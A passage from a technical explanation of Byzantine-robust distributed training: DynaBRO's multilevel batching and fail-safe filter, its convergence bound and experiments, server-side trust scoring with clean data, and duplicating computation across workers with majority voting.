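Since $J$ has probability $2^{-J}$, the factor $2^J$ cancels in the expected value, and the differences add up to the expected result of the largest permitted batch, which has between $T/2$ and $T$ samples. For $T=10{,}000$, that batch has 8,192 samples, but a worker computes at most about 20 gradients per round on average. The estimate is still noisy from round to round, but this noise averages out over the run, unlike a bias that attackers repeat in every round.

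Step 4 is risky if a worker turns Byzantine while computing its batch. Even one forged gradient can corrupt the average, and the server then multiplies the difference $\hat g^J - \hat g^{J-1}$ by $2^J$. DynaBRO therefore adds a fail-safe filter. If the noise is bounded and no worker turns Byzantine mid-batch, the distance between $\hat g^J$ and $\hat g^{J-1}$ should be at most of order $V/\sqrt{2^J}$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the distance is larger, the server uses $\hat g^0$ alone.

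The convergence theorem counts only the rounds in which the set of Byzantine workers changes during the computation. Calling their number $S$, the average squared gradient is at most of order

$$V\sqrt{\frac{L(f(x_0)-f^\star)\gamma}{T}}+\frac{V^2\gamma S}{T},\qquad\gamma=2\kappa+\frac1n,$$

ignoring logarithms. About $\sqrt T$ such rounds do not worsen the order of the rate, which means roughly 100 in a run of 10,000 rounds. More of them slow convergence, but the error still goes to zero if $S$ grows more slowly than $T$. Changes *between* rounds do no harm at all, even if they happen every time, so the attack on momentum does not defeat this method.

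This is consistent with the 2021 remark that no algorithm can converge if the set changes in every round, because that remark assumes that each worker sends one gradient per round with persistent noise. In DynaBRO, a worker that stays honest for the whole round can average away most of its noise before the set changes. If the set could also change between the individual gradients of a batch, the attackers could forge the same share of every worker's gradients, as in the impossibility proof. Then $S=T$, and the last term of the bound would no longer go to zero.

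In an MNIST experiment, 8 of 17 workers were Byzantine and flipped the signs of their gradients, and the server applied a trimmed mean. Momentum with $\beta=0.99$ failed when the set of Byzantine workers changed every 100 rounds, while momentum with $\beta=0.9$ still worked when the set changed every 20 rounds. With the same total number of gradients, DynaBRO's accuracy was stable at every switching rate tested. These runs did not use the fail-safe filter. On CIFAR-10, momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO when few workers were Byzantine at a time, and DynaBRO did much better when many were.

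The method computes about $\log T$ times as many gradients as worker momentum, and other workers may have to wait when a round needs a large batch. Its analysis assumes that workers have identical data, and applying it directly to workers with different data gives worse bounds than existing methods.

### Trusted data at the server

A server with clean data of its own can test each message. It could, for example, apply a worker's gradient $g$ on its own and measure how much this lowers the loss $f_S$ on the server's sample:

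$$f_S(x)-f_S(x-\eta g).$$

The server can then give more weight to messages that lower this trial loss, or ignore those that raise it. Ruan and colleagues classify methods by Xie and colleagues (2019) and Molodtsov and colleagues (2026) as using trust scores instead of robust aggregation. They note that such methods typically need clean data at the server, which is often unavailable.

On the parabolas from the impossibility proof, a server that ignored all workers and minimized the average loss on $N$ clean samples would have an expected excess loss of $\sigma^2/(2N\mu)$. In the 300-worker example, 400 samples would give an expected excess loss of 0.00125, which equals the theorem's lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms. But a server with enough clean data to train the whole model well would hardly need the workers.

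Small samples make the test unreliable. Suppose an attacker adds a bias of $0.25\sigma$ to its gradient. The server's own gradient from $N$ samples has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so $N$ must reach 144 before the bias is three times this error. Even crude attacks can succeed. Zeno had an accuracy of 22% under sign-flipping, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues suspect that it used too few samples to recognise the reversed gradients.

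When workers hold different data, the server's sample must represent the data of all the honest workers. In the ten-worker example, if the sample resembles only the first nine workers' data, its trial loss is $x^2/2$. At $x=0$, any step along the tenth worker's gradient raises this loss, so the server would reject that gradient even if the tenth worker were honest. A sample that also covered data like the tenth worker's could help the server determine whether that worker is honest, because it adds information that the workers' messages lack. A company with a carefully checked dataset might have such a sample, but it is much harder to obtain when the workers are phones whose owners' data must stay private.

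### Giving several workers the same computation

The server can also avoid the noise problem by assigning the same samples to several workers. Honest workers with the same samples and the same model compute the same gradient, so Byzantine workers cannot pass off a wrong gradient as noise. If at most $f$ workers are Byzantine in a round, the server can give each mini-batch to $2f+1$ workers and accept the gradient that most of them return. This recovers every honest gradient exactly, whatever the noise distribution. It also works if the set of Byzantine workers changes in every round, because the server doesn't need records from earlier rounds.

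With 5 attackers among 25 workers, each mini-batch needs 11 copies, so the workers do 11 times as much computation for the same number of samples. Random groups of five would require less computation, but attackers would form a majority in one of the five groups in about 19% of rounds. The server would still need a robust rule to combine the groups' results, which would again differ because of noise. Honest workers must also compute in exactly the same way, since different hardware can round numbers differently.

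Sharing data would also remove the ambiguity in the ten-worker example. If the server gives the tenth worker's data to two others, at least two of the three will report the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues consider methods based on such duplication suitable for a data centre, but not for federated learning.
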